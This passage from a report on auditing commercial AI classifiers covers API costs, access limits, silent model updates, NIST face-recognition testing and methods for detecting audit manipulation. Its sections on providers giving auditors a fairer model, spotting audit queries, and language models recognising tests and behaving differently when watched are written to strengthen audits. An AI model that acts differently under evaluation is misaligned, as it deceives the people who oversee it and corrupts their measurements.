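Queries are often cheap. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, and the test cost the ACLU $12.33. At an illustrative price of $1 per 1,000 calls, the five million queries in the 2024 audit of moderation filters would cost $5,000.

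Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle. The table shows how long a million queries would take at the fastest listed speed, and what they would cost for comments of 300 characters, about the average length in one of the datasets. It uses the limits and prices that Hartmann and colleagues recorded for that audit.

| Service (2024) | Queries per second | Time for a million | Price for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
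| OpenAI Moderation | 25 | 11 hours | free |
| Amazon Comprehend | 20 | 14 hours | $300 |
| Google Natural Language | 10 | 28 hours | $1,500 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 10 | 28 hours | $400 |
| Perspective API | 1 | 12 days | free |

Hartmann and colleagues' most demanding experiment measured how much each word contributed to a filter's score, which requires scoring many versions of the same text. For Perspective API and Microsoft's filter, this took two weeks of continuous requests. Sending all five million queries at one per second would have taken 58 days. Auditors who spread queries over extra accounts to save time risk breaching terms like OpenAI's, which forbid customers from getting around usage limits.

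Query-saving methods save little money at these prices. BAFA's largest saving, about 5,800 queries, is worth less than $6 at the illustrative price of $1 per 1,000 calls. Such methods are far more useful when a provider allows only a few hundred queries. For most audits, people's time costs more than the API. Balakrishnan and colleagues' human ratings cost about $6,000, while sending their 8,000 generated faces to a product would cost $8 at the same price.

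### Products that companies withdraw or restrict

Gender Shades tested three gender classifiers, and only Face++'s is still available. When IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020, its chief executive told Congress that the company opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Microsoft began retiring its predictions of gender, age and emotion in 2022.

Microsoft also restricted who could use the rest of its Face API. According to a 2024 copy of the *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, customers had to register, and the service was open only to "approved customers and partners". The company's 2026 Azure terms still ban US police departments from using its facial recognition services.

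Such decisions may prevent harm, but they also make it impossible to repeat earlier audits. McDuff and colleagues, for example, did not make clear which setting their search used on IBM's product. A critic could reanalyse the product's responses if the researchers saved them, but nobody can send it new faces.

Microsoft promises Azure customers 12 months' notice before it removes an important feature, unless security, legal or performance reasons require faster action. This gives auditors time for a final test. The promise doesn't cover previews, and it applies only to removals, so the company may still change the model behind a feature without announcing it. Auditors should therefore save every input and the complete reply, with the date and any version number.

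A company that requires outsiders to get approval decides who may examine its product. If it turns away its critics, the published audits may make the product look better than it is, even if every audit is honest.

### Products that researchers cannot buy

Only organisations can buy many of the classifiers that most affect people's lives, so a researcher usually cannot open an account for an employer's CV screener or a bank's fraud detector. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the web for a matching face, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the ACLU not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. This restriction protects the people in the photographs but also keeps out most independent auditors.

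Some vendors cooperate if researchers accept conditions. Chandra and colleagues agreed not to name the companies whose deepfake detectors they tested, so their readers could not tell which detector to buy.

Researchers can sometimes get access through a public body that uses the system. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, cite Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, which was biased against immigrants; journalists had obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests. In other cases, such as an algorithm used by Austria's employment service, researchers received only documents. Documents can show which facts about a person a system uses, but auditors cannot calculate its error rates unless the documents include test results.

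When none of this works, researchers test a stand-in, as most of the hiring studies did.

### How much access does an audit need?

Even unlimited queries may not be enough for a rigorous audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss important problems. Such auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which inputs they think to try. They also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, and their findings give the developer little help in fixing a flaw.

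Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor see the model's weights and internal calculations. For a face classifier, the auditor could then calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for the wrong answer, and adjust the image accordingly. Without this access, McDuff and colleagues had to look for failures one paid query at a time. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its training data and internal test results.

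White-box access can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor can find cases of this by querying the chatbot, but cannot show that it never happens. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot would be very unlikely to be adapting to that information. This is stronger evidence, though the auditor's classifiers may have been too weak to find the signal.

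Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They point out that developers can use the same training data or the same model design and end up with models that behave quite differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to find out what it does. Other information can still expose a bad design decision. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen those weights could have questioned them earlier.

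Cen and Alur also describe an audit as a hypothesis test. They call a classifier f compliant if g(f) ≤ 0, where g is a measure the auditor or regulator chooses. If the rule limits the gap between two groups' pass rates, g(f) is the size of the gap minus the largest gap allowed. The auditor can assume the classifier is compliant and look for strong evidence that it is not, or assume it is not compliant until the evidence shows otherwise.

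An audit's result can depend on whether the auditor or the company has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit on the gap in pass rates is five percentage points, and a hiring filter passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The measured gap is ten points, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 23. The filter passes the audit if the auditor has to prove that the gap exceeds five points, but fails if the company has to prove that it doesn't. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same pass rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points, and the filter would fail either way.

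The burden of proof affects how much access a company will want to give. When the auditor has to prove a violation, the company benefits from supplying as little data as possible. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's law on hiring software, which calls for statistically significant audits without stating what the auditor should assume at the start. When the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to provide more data, but a small firm may fail the audit simply because it has too few applicants.

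A provider could recognise an auditor's account and give it better answers, so black-box results may not reflect how a system behaves in practice. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that such results are guaranteed to do so, and they list this danger as unsolved at the end of their paper. They also warn about repeated testing. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

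The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with rare and dangerous failures in powerful general models, which a sample of queries can easily miss. Someone comparing a face analyser's error rates for two groups can often manage with queries and correct labels. Such an auditor usually lacks a representative sample of customers' inputs, which for many deployed classifiers would be more useful than the model's weights. Cen and Alur similarly conclude that an auditor of hiring tools who knows the distribution of applicants may need only black-box access.

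### Why providers set limits

Providers have some good reasons for restricting access. A list of hateful sentences that a moderation filter misses is useful to the filter's developers but also shows abusers how to get past it. Rate limits help keep one customer from overloading a service that others depend on. If a company gave every self-described auditor unlimited access, some would use it for other purposes.

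A competitor can also copy a product by training its own model on the product's answers. The risk grows if auditors see the weights. Casper and colleagues propose leaving the model on the company's servers and letting auditors run their analyses remotely. Auditors could also sign confidentiality agreements and work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Remote access needs careful design, since some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. These precautions make little sense for a simple audit that needs only a few thousand queries.

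Privacy matters most when auditors ask for training data or customers' inputs, which may contain real people's photographs or CVs. Cen and Alur note that European data protection law requires such access to be necessary and proportionate. Auditors can generate faces instead of sending a company new photographs of real people, but this doesn't protect anyone whose photograph is already in the company's data.

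Companies also worry about misleading tests. Amazon objected that the ACLU had counted any match with at least 80% confidence, while Amazon recommended 99% for police work. The objection matters for police forces that followed this advice, but 80% was the product's default, so the ACLU tested a setting that customers were likely to use.

Some published audits contain mistakes, such as McDuff and colleagues' overstated conclusion about racial differences. But a ban on publication would not have improved the analysis, and it would have kept readers from finding the error. AWS's requirement that auditors disclose how to repeat a test is a better way to address such mistakes than a ban.

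### Safe harbours and legal rights to access

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two such promises, one not to sue researchers who test systems in good faith and report problems responsibly, and one not to close their accounts for it. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, had repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether the generator reproduced copyrighted film images.

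The second promise is harder to keep, because an abuser and a researcher may send the same inputs. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could vouch for researchers, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals against suspensions. Without such outside review, the company alone would decide whether its critics had acted in good faith. In response to an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to academic research on model safety, though its limits remained unclear.

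The following year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, companies would accept reports about more than security holes, and a shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected. This would suit reporting a photograph that fools several companies' classifiers. A difference in error rates between groups is harder to report because, to check it, the company needs the whole test set and the analysis, and it may have to retrain the model to fix the problem.

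Protections for outside researchers have been adopted piecemeal. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI researchers who bypass technical locks. It reasoned that their difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, not from the copyright rule at issue. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

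The European Union has gone further for large online platforms. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on October 29, 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern risks to society in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or measures against those risks. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

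The law also gives researchers a right to access public data on these platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

These rights could help someone study how a large social network moderates posts, but they do not cover a company that only sells face analysers or CV screeners. Hartmann and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable access. They want lawmakers to add it, at least for high-risk systems, and to let journalists and campaign groups request platform data too.

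## Whether auditors get the same answers as customers

Customers may get different answers from the ones an auditor received. The provider may have updated the model since the audit, or it may serve several versions under one name, so that an auditor and a customer use different versions on the same day. The provider may also deliberately give auditors better answers than customers, which is known as audit manipulation. Updates and mixed versions are common and usually innocent. Manipulation is the hardest of the three to detect, and researchers have studied it mostly in theory and simulation.

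### Silent updates and mixed versions

Commercial classifiers were changing before chatbots became popular. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) looked for changes in APIs that classify sentiment, speech commands and facial emotions, including face products from Google, Microsoft and Face++. *HAPI* (2022) is a dataset of API predictions collected from 2020 to 2022. In it, about 10% of Amazon's sentiment predictions for a set of film reviews changed between tests, while accuracy changed by only about 1%.

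Stable overall accuracy can therefore hide changes that matter to an audit. Suppose a filter changes its answer on 100 of 1,000 comments, correcting 55 old errors and making 45 new ones. Its accuracy rises by one percentage point. But if all the new errors are on the 300 comments about one group, and none of the corrections are, the error rate on those comments rises by 15 percentage points.

Language models also change without notice. Dai and colleagues ran fortnightly tests and found that GPT-4.1 had started refusing more text about Israel. They also saw GPT-5 begin to refuse text about medication abortion in early September 2025.

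A provider can also run many configurations at the same time. OpenAI's older API attaches a "fingerprint" to each reply, a code identifying the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt, account and settings. A dated version of GPT-4o, which is supposed to stay fixed, varied least, but it still returned 37 different fingerprints, with the most common on only 18.8% of replies. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

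OpenAI has not published exactly what a fingerprint covers, so a new one does not prove that the answers changed. But an auditor who records only the model's name cannot show later which configuration the audit tested.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

When a classifier returns scores, an auditor can save a few hundred inputs with their scores and send them again later. If the scores normally repeat exactly, a single difference reveals a change, but if they fluctuate, the auditor needs a statistical test.

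Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test for changes in language models. They send the letter "x" and ask for a single token (a word or part of a word), along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. For each token, they compare the average log probability in an earlier and a later batch of replies, then average the sizes of these differences. To check whether the result is more than noise, they repeatedly pool the two batches, split them at random, and count how often the split produces a difference at least as large.

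In experiments with small models, the test could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an established method that compares whole replies. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

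They found no changes at OpenAI, although Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded hundreds of fingerprints there. Both results can be right, because the configurations may give nearly identical answers. The monitoring also compares one day's average with the next, so it would miss a steady mixture of different configurations.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles such mixtures. It is meant to catch a provider that answers, say, one request in ten with a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, and the test has three steps:

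1. Run the advertised model locally and score how surprising each of the API's replies is under it.
2. Adjust for the "temperature", a setting that makes all replies more or less random, because honest providers choose different settings.
3. Count the replies that remain very surprising, and compare the count with a threshold based on many legitimate settings.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of replies with another model's, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, calibrated against the same range of legitimate settings, caught none in the main comparison. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

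This method is little help with most face analysers and CV screeners, because their weights are rarely public. For those products, an auditor has to resend saved inputs instead, which shows only whether the answers to those inputs changed, not why.

### A better-behaved model for auditors

Suppose a hiring filter accepts 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women when customers use it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, and a common US rule of thumb requires at least 0.8. When an auditor queries the filter with the same applicants, the provider changes 10 of the 70 rejections of women to acceptances. The auditor sees 40 women accepted and a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the filter passes, even though customers still get the original answers.

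Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, describe this with two models, one that answers customers and one that answers the auditor. The manipulation rate γ is the share of the disadvantaged group's rejections that the provider reverses for the auditor, here 10/70 or about 14%. If μ is the ratio that customers experience and Y is the acceptance rate of the advantaged group, then

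ratio shown to the auditor = μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y.

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.857 + 0.143/0.5 = 0.8. Ignoring sampling error, the smallest manipulation that passes is γ = (0.8 − μ)/(1/Y − μ). (The paper's own formula for this limit gives a negative number, apparently because of a misprint. The version here follows from the equation in its appendix.)

An auditor who has only the audit interface cannot detect that a provider has switched to a fairer model for the audit, because an honest provider that gives everyone the fairer model could have sent exactly the same replies. More queries would only measure the fairer model more precisely. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that detection is impossible for any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, as long as the auditor has no outside information about the right answers or about what customers receive.

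### Checking against a second source

Auditors can check whether they get the same answers as customers by comparing the audit interface with a source the provider does not control, such as decisions that real customers received. The two sources seldom match exactly. A job portal may have no field for gender, for example, so the auditor has to guess it from the first name before submitting the same case to the audit interface. Some answers will then differ even if the provider is honest.

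Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a matching rule for French first names that works in 94.2% of cases when the provider is honest. In 127 comparisons, an honest provider produces 7.4 mismatches on average, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. The auditor can therefore treat 13 or more mismatches as evidence of manipulation.

If the provider manipulates a share γ of the compared cases, the chance of a mismatch rises to

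γp + (1 − γ)q,

and the chance of detection is the probability that 127 comparisons with this mismatch rate produce more than 12 mismatches.

For the hiring filter, the chance of detecting manipulation depends on whose decisions the auditor compares. If the auditor picks only female customers whom the filter rejected, the provider has altered 14% of the cases. The mismatch rate is then 0.143 × 0.942 + 0.857 × 0.058, or about 18%, so the auditor can expect about 23 mismatches and will detect the manipulation more than 99% of the time. If the auditor instead picks customers at random, half of them women, the provider has altered 5% of the cases. The expected number of mismatches falls to 13 and the chance of detection to about 54%.

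In a simulation with US census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% detection rate with 127 comparisons at γ = 32%, but their formula gives nearly 100%. The formula applies γ to every comparison, while their definition applies it only to the disadvantaged group, which may explain part of the gap. The detection rate fell to 37% when the simulated provider reversed only the rejections closest to the cut-off.

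The auditor has to estimate p without the provider's help, because a provider that persuaded the auditor to expect mismatches in 18% of cases would make 23 mismatches out of 127 look normal. The second source must also give genuine answers, so the provider must not be able to recognise the auditor there. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users, though a product's terms may forbid some of this.

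### Some models are harder to audit

A provider can also answer every audit query honestly and switch models afterwards. Repeating the test won't reveal the switch if the new model gives the same answers on the auditor's original inputs. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) asked how much it protects an auditor to know what type of model the provider uses.

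For a type flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the protection is minimal. Past answers then say nothing about how the new model will treat other inputs. The gap between two groups' acceptance rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. After the audit, the range still open to the provider has width

2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has tested. Testing 10% of both groups leaves a width of 1.8. Only the number of inputs tested in each group matters, so no clever choice of queries beats random sampling. This limits what query-saving methods such as BAFA can offer. They can measure today's gap cheaply, but they cannot stop a provider with a flexible model from changing it tomorrow.

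Godinot and colleagues tested four families of fairly simple models on data about income, reoffending and exam results. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. On the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted best on new data were easy to audit, so an honest company would probably choose an easily audited model. But in 10 of the 12 combinations of model family and dataset, a dishonest company could choose the version that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. They did not test large neural networks like those in most face analysers and moderation filters, though such networks are usually very flexible.

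Auditors can respond by returning with new inputs. Generated inputs make this cheap, because the auditor can produce a fresh set for every visit.

### Hiding the questions from the provider

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, published in August 2026, takes a different approach. The provider knows that an audit is under way but not which answers will count. The procedure works as follows:

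1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
2. The provider runs its classifier on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table. Any later change to the table would no longer match the digest.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample from the candidate set and sends an encrypted request for each answer. The provider's computer combines the request with the whole table and returns an encrypted result, which only the auditor can read. This technique is called private information retrieval.
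4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from the sample.

The provider doesn't learn which inputs the auditor picked or which answers it sent back. But it knows the candidate set, and probably the fairness measure, so it can still falsify answers throughout the table before committing to them. To detect this, the auditor includes some canaries, inputs whose real answers the auditor already knows, for instance from a customer's account. The auditor catches the provider if the table's answer for a canary differs from the real one.

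A provider that knows the 400 inputs in an audit with two equal groups can hide one percentage point of excess gap by changing two answers. If it knows only that the auditor will draw 400 inputs at random from a candidate set of 2,000, changing ten answers has the same effect on average, but the provider would still fail about half the time because the gap varies from sample to sample. By the paper's formula, changing 220 answers is enough for a 95% chance of passing, though a smaller number would also work. A rough calculation gives about 85 if acceptance rates are near 50% and the tolerance is reasonably generous.

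The table shows three of the paper's seven simulations, in which a provider tries to hide half of its gap and the auditor has 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden sample | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
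| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These results make the method look better than it is. All seven simulations assume that a provider facing a hidden sample changes enough answers to remove its gap entirely, while in the ordinary audit it changes only enough to remove half. Doubling the candidate set also doubles the number of changes, but the share of changed answers, which determines how often canaries catch the provider, stays the same. The higher detection rates therefore come entirely from assuming that the provider plays it safe. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of failing could change as small a share of answers as before. Under this method, the provider must choose between that risk and a greater chance of being caught.

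Retrieving an answer from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond and eight kilobytes of traffic. With an 8 GiB table, it takes under four seconds. These figures exclude the initial preparation, and the provider also has to run its classifier on the whole candidate set.

This method's assumptions are more demanding. The provider has to cooperate, so the method suits regulators more than independent researchers. The candidate set has to resemble what customers submit, or the provider could behave well on it and badly on other inputs. Generated inputs can fill a large candidate set cheaply, but if the canaries are real photographs and the rest are generated, the provider may be able to pick out the canaries.

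### What access to the model would add

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares how much different resources help an auditor. In one simulation with 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input instead of its real answer. Access to the classifier's internal calculations helped auditors detect this far more than extra queries or computing power did. Queries and computing power mattered more for measuring a gap between groups. These results give auditors who suspect manipulation a reason to negotiate for internal access instead of a larger query allowance. But genuine internal data from the model an auditor examines would not show that customers get the same model.

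Ristea and Mavroudis describe an attestation system in which the provider runs its model inside secure hardware that signs every answer and identifies the exact model and settings behind it. If auditors and customers receive the same identification, they are using the same configuration. Comparing the identifications would reveal silent updates, mixed versions and deliberate switches. But attestation would require new infrastructure and the provider's participation, and it would fail if the provider controlled the whole signing system.

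### Inputs that give the audit away

A provider can serve auditors a different model only if it can tell audit queries from ordinary ones. The account may identify the auditor, and so may thousands of similar requests at regular intervals. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could recognise their hourly prompt, "x", and send a consistent reply to that prompt alone.

A provider may be able to detect an audit from the generated images alone. Some deepfake detectors identify the output of well-known image generators almost perfectly, so the provider of a face analyser could run one on every incoming image and send the generated faces to a different model. Submitting the same generated face from an auditor's account and a customer's account would not reveal this, because both copies would go to that model. The auditor also has to compare results on real photographs.

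Among text inputs, those made from templates are the easiest to spot. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked three people and three language models which of three political prompts a real person was most likely to have typed. One prompt came from real chat logs, one from a template and one from a language model.

| Judges | Real prompt ranked first | Model-written prompt ranked first | Template ranked first |
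|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| Language models | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |

The language models were better than people at picking out templates, but they classified model-written prompts as real at least as often as they did real prompts. An auditor of a moderation filter can therefore make a test less conspicuous by having a model write varied texts, though this gives the auditor somewhat less control over the wording.

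When the product under audit is a language model, the model may recognise the test without help from the provider. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid question formats and obviously invented names among the cues that models pick up. How much this changes their answers is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that such a change is possible. But it also cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

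Auditors can make their queries harder to recognise by mixing generated inputs with real ones, compressing images as a phone or website would, and sending queries at irregular times. Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend using several accounts and locations, where the terms allow it.

### How many cases are known?

The research proves that a provider could answer auditors with one classifier and customers with another, but it documents no case of a provider doing so. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite differences between TikTok's API and its public site during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system, but they do not show that either company intended them.

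The nearest documented case involves a search tool rather than a classifier. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, which made its advertising look cleaner than it was.

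The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that switching is rare, since an auditor with a single interface could not have detected it. It is still a reason not to accuse a company over a few mismatches. An auditor who finds mismatches should first submit the same inputs through both channels at the same time, which rules out an update between the two tests, and then repeat this on several days and accounts. If the mismatches come from different versions running at once, they should go in both directions. If nearly all of them make the auditor's results look fairer, manipulation is the more likely explanation, though proving intent would probably require internal documents or a witness.

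If an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen customer decisions with the answers from the audit interface and finds no differences, the auditor can claim that fewer than about 1% of such decisions differed at the time. Without such a comparison, the auditor can make claims only about the answers the audit received.

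## Standing programmes that test commercial models

An audit describes a product at the time of the test, and the vendor may replace it a month later. Standing programmes repeat the same kind of test as new versions appear. They differ in who supplies the model, holds the test data, runs the test and publishes the scores, and these arrangements determine who can influence the results. In the Podonos speech benchmark, for example, vendors run their own models and choose whether to publish their scores.

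### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST has the longest-running programme. It began testing face recognition vendors in 2000 and split the programme in two in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). FRTE tests whether algorithms can match faces, and FATE tests face analysis, such as estimating a person's age.

Vendors send NIST their algorithms as software. NIST runs each algorithm on photographs that vendors cannot see and publishes the error rates next to the vendor's name. The main test set for its report on searches of large databases contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people (NIST, 2020). Vendors can submit a new algorithm every four months in most tracks.

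NIST runs vendors' algorithms on its own computers. Vendors therefore cannot train on the test images, or recognise an auditor's queries and answer them with a different model, as they could in an audit through an API. But a vendor can still submit a better algorithm than the one it sells.

FRTE has two main tests. In the one-to-one test, the algorithm checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In the one-to-many test, it searches a database for the person in a photograph. By March 2026 vendors had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A new entry from Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs. It failed to match 1.08% of the pairs that showed the same person, at a setting that falsely matches one in a million pairs of different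 people.

NIST's age estimation test is closer to an audit of a deployed classifier. It measures how many years, on average, an algorithm's estimate differs from a person's true age. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that Yoti led one table and Regula another in the January 2026 results. Because there are so many tables, several vendors can truthfully advertise a first place. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test that August, and a buyer would need to check which table the claim refers to.

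### False matches by group

NIST publishes one-to-many results for eight groups: men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the gallery contains 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 people, and NIST searches it with 858,098 photographs from application offices. Like McDuff and colleagues, NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents, so the results may not apply directly to Black Americans, for example.

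A search can miss a person who is in the gallery or return a false match for someone who is not. Raising the similarity score required for a match reduces false matches but increases misses. NIST sets this threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match, then uses the same threshold for everyone else.

For one algorithm that NIST highlights, the false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

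These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the gallery, because a search has more chances of a false match when the gallery contains more people from the searched person's group. NIST corrects for this by dividing a group's false match rate by the number of its people in the gallery. The gallery has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the ratio of 200 falls to about 60. The correction raises the ratio for West African women. In one NIST example, their false match rate was 19 times that of Eastern European women, but the gallery contains only 10,675 West African women, so the corrected ratio is about 50. A police force with many West African women in its database could therefore see a ratio much higher than the published 19.

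False match rates also vary with age. At the same threshold, an algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each pair in these one-to-one tests shows two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, but they are closer to what happens when an impostor picks a similar person's document.

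The Security Industry Association objects in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that error rates can differ by a large ratio and still be tiny. In one of its examples, an algorithm falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, ten times the rate for white men. A rate that low is reassuring for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but much less so for a search, where small chances of error add up over thousands of comparisons.

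NIST illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose an algorithm falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs of women and one in 10 million pairs of men, and never confuses a woman with a man. The approximate chance that a search returns a false match is

number of people of the same sex in the gallery × false match rate per pair.

This gives 20% for women and 0.8% for men, even though women are the minority in the gallery. The exact figure for women is 18%, because one search can produce several false matches. The formula does not apply to some search algorithms, which keep false matches steady as the gallery grows.

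NIST's 2019 study of face recognition found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, replied that some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches. NIST's December 2025 summary is consistent with both claims, since the errors of leading algorithms are still generally uneven across groups, with some exceptions. A buyer therefore has to look up the results for the particular algorithm, because neither the average nor the best result describes it.

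### The algorithm tested and the product sold

NIST says the programme covers prototypes as well as commercial products. In a 2015 NIST video test, Neurotechnology entered an experimental algorithm that matched none of its products, according to the company's *FIVE Evaluation*. It later built the algorithm into its products. A buyer should ask the vendor for the exact name of its NIST entry and ask whether the product uses the same version.

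Even when a customer uses the same algorithm that was tested, the customer supplies the camera, the threshold and the people being scanned. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, argue that NIST's images are too good to represent street surveillance. They cite trials by London's police in which independent reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

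NIST replies that high false match rates can occur without bad photographs, because large differences between groups appear even with good portraits. This rebuts the claim that image quality alone causes the false matches, but it does not show that an algorithm with low error rates in NIST's tests will have low error rates on the street. NIST itself says that poor photographs increase misses and that its images do not cover every kind of defect.

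The London figure may also be partly due to how few of the people who walk past a police camera are on the watchlist. When matches are that rare, false alerts can outnumber correct ones even if the algorithm is accurate. The same can happen with deepfake detectors on a platform where fakes are rare.

Some failures happen at face detection, before matching begins. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, that tested systems under more realistic conditions. In some scenarios, systems based on older, openly available methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. A test that uses only well-lit portraits could miss such a problem, though these results do not describe the leading commercial products.

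NIST's format also excludes some widely used products. It cannot assess Apple's Face ID, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*. Face ID relies on the phone's depth sensor, so ordinary photographs cannot test it.

### AITE: blind tests for other kinds of models

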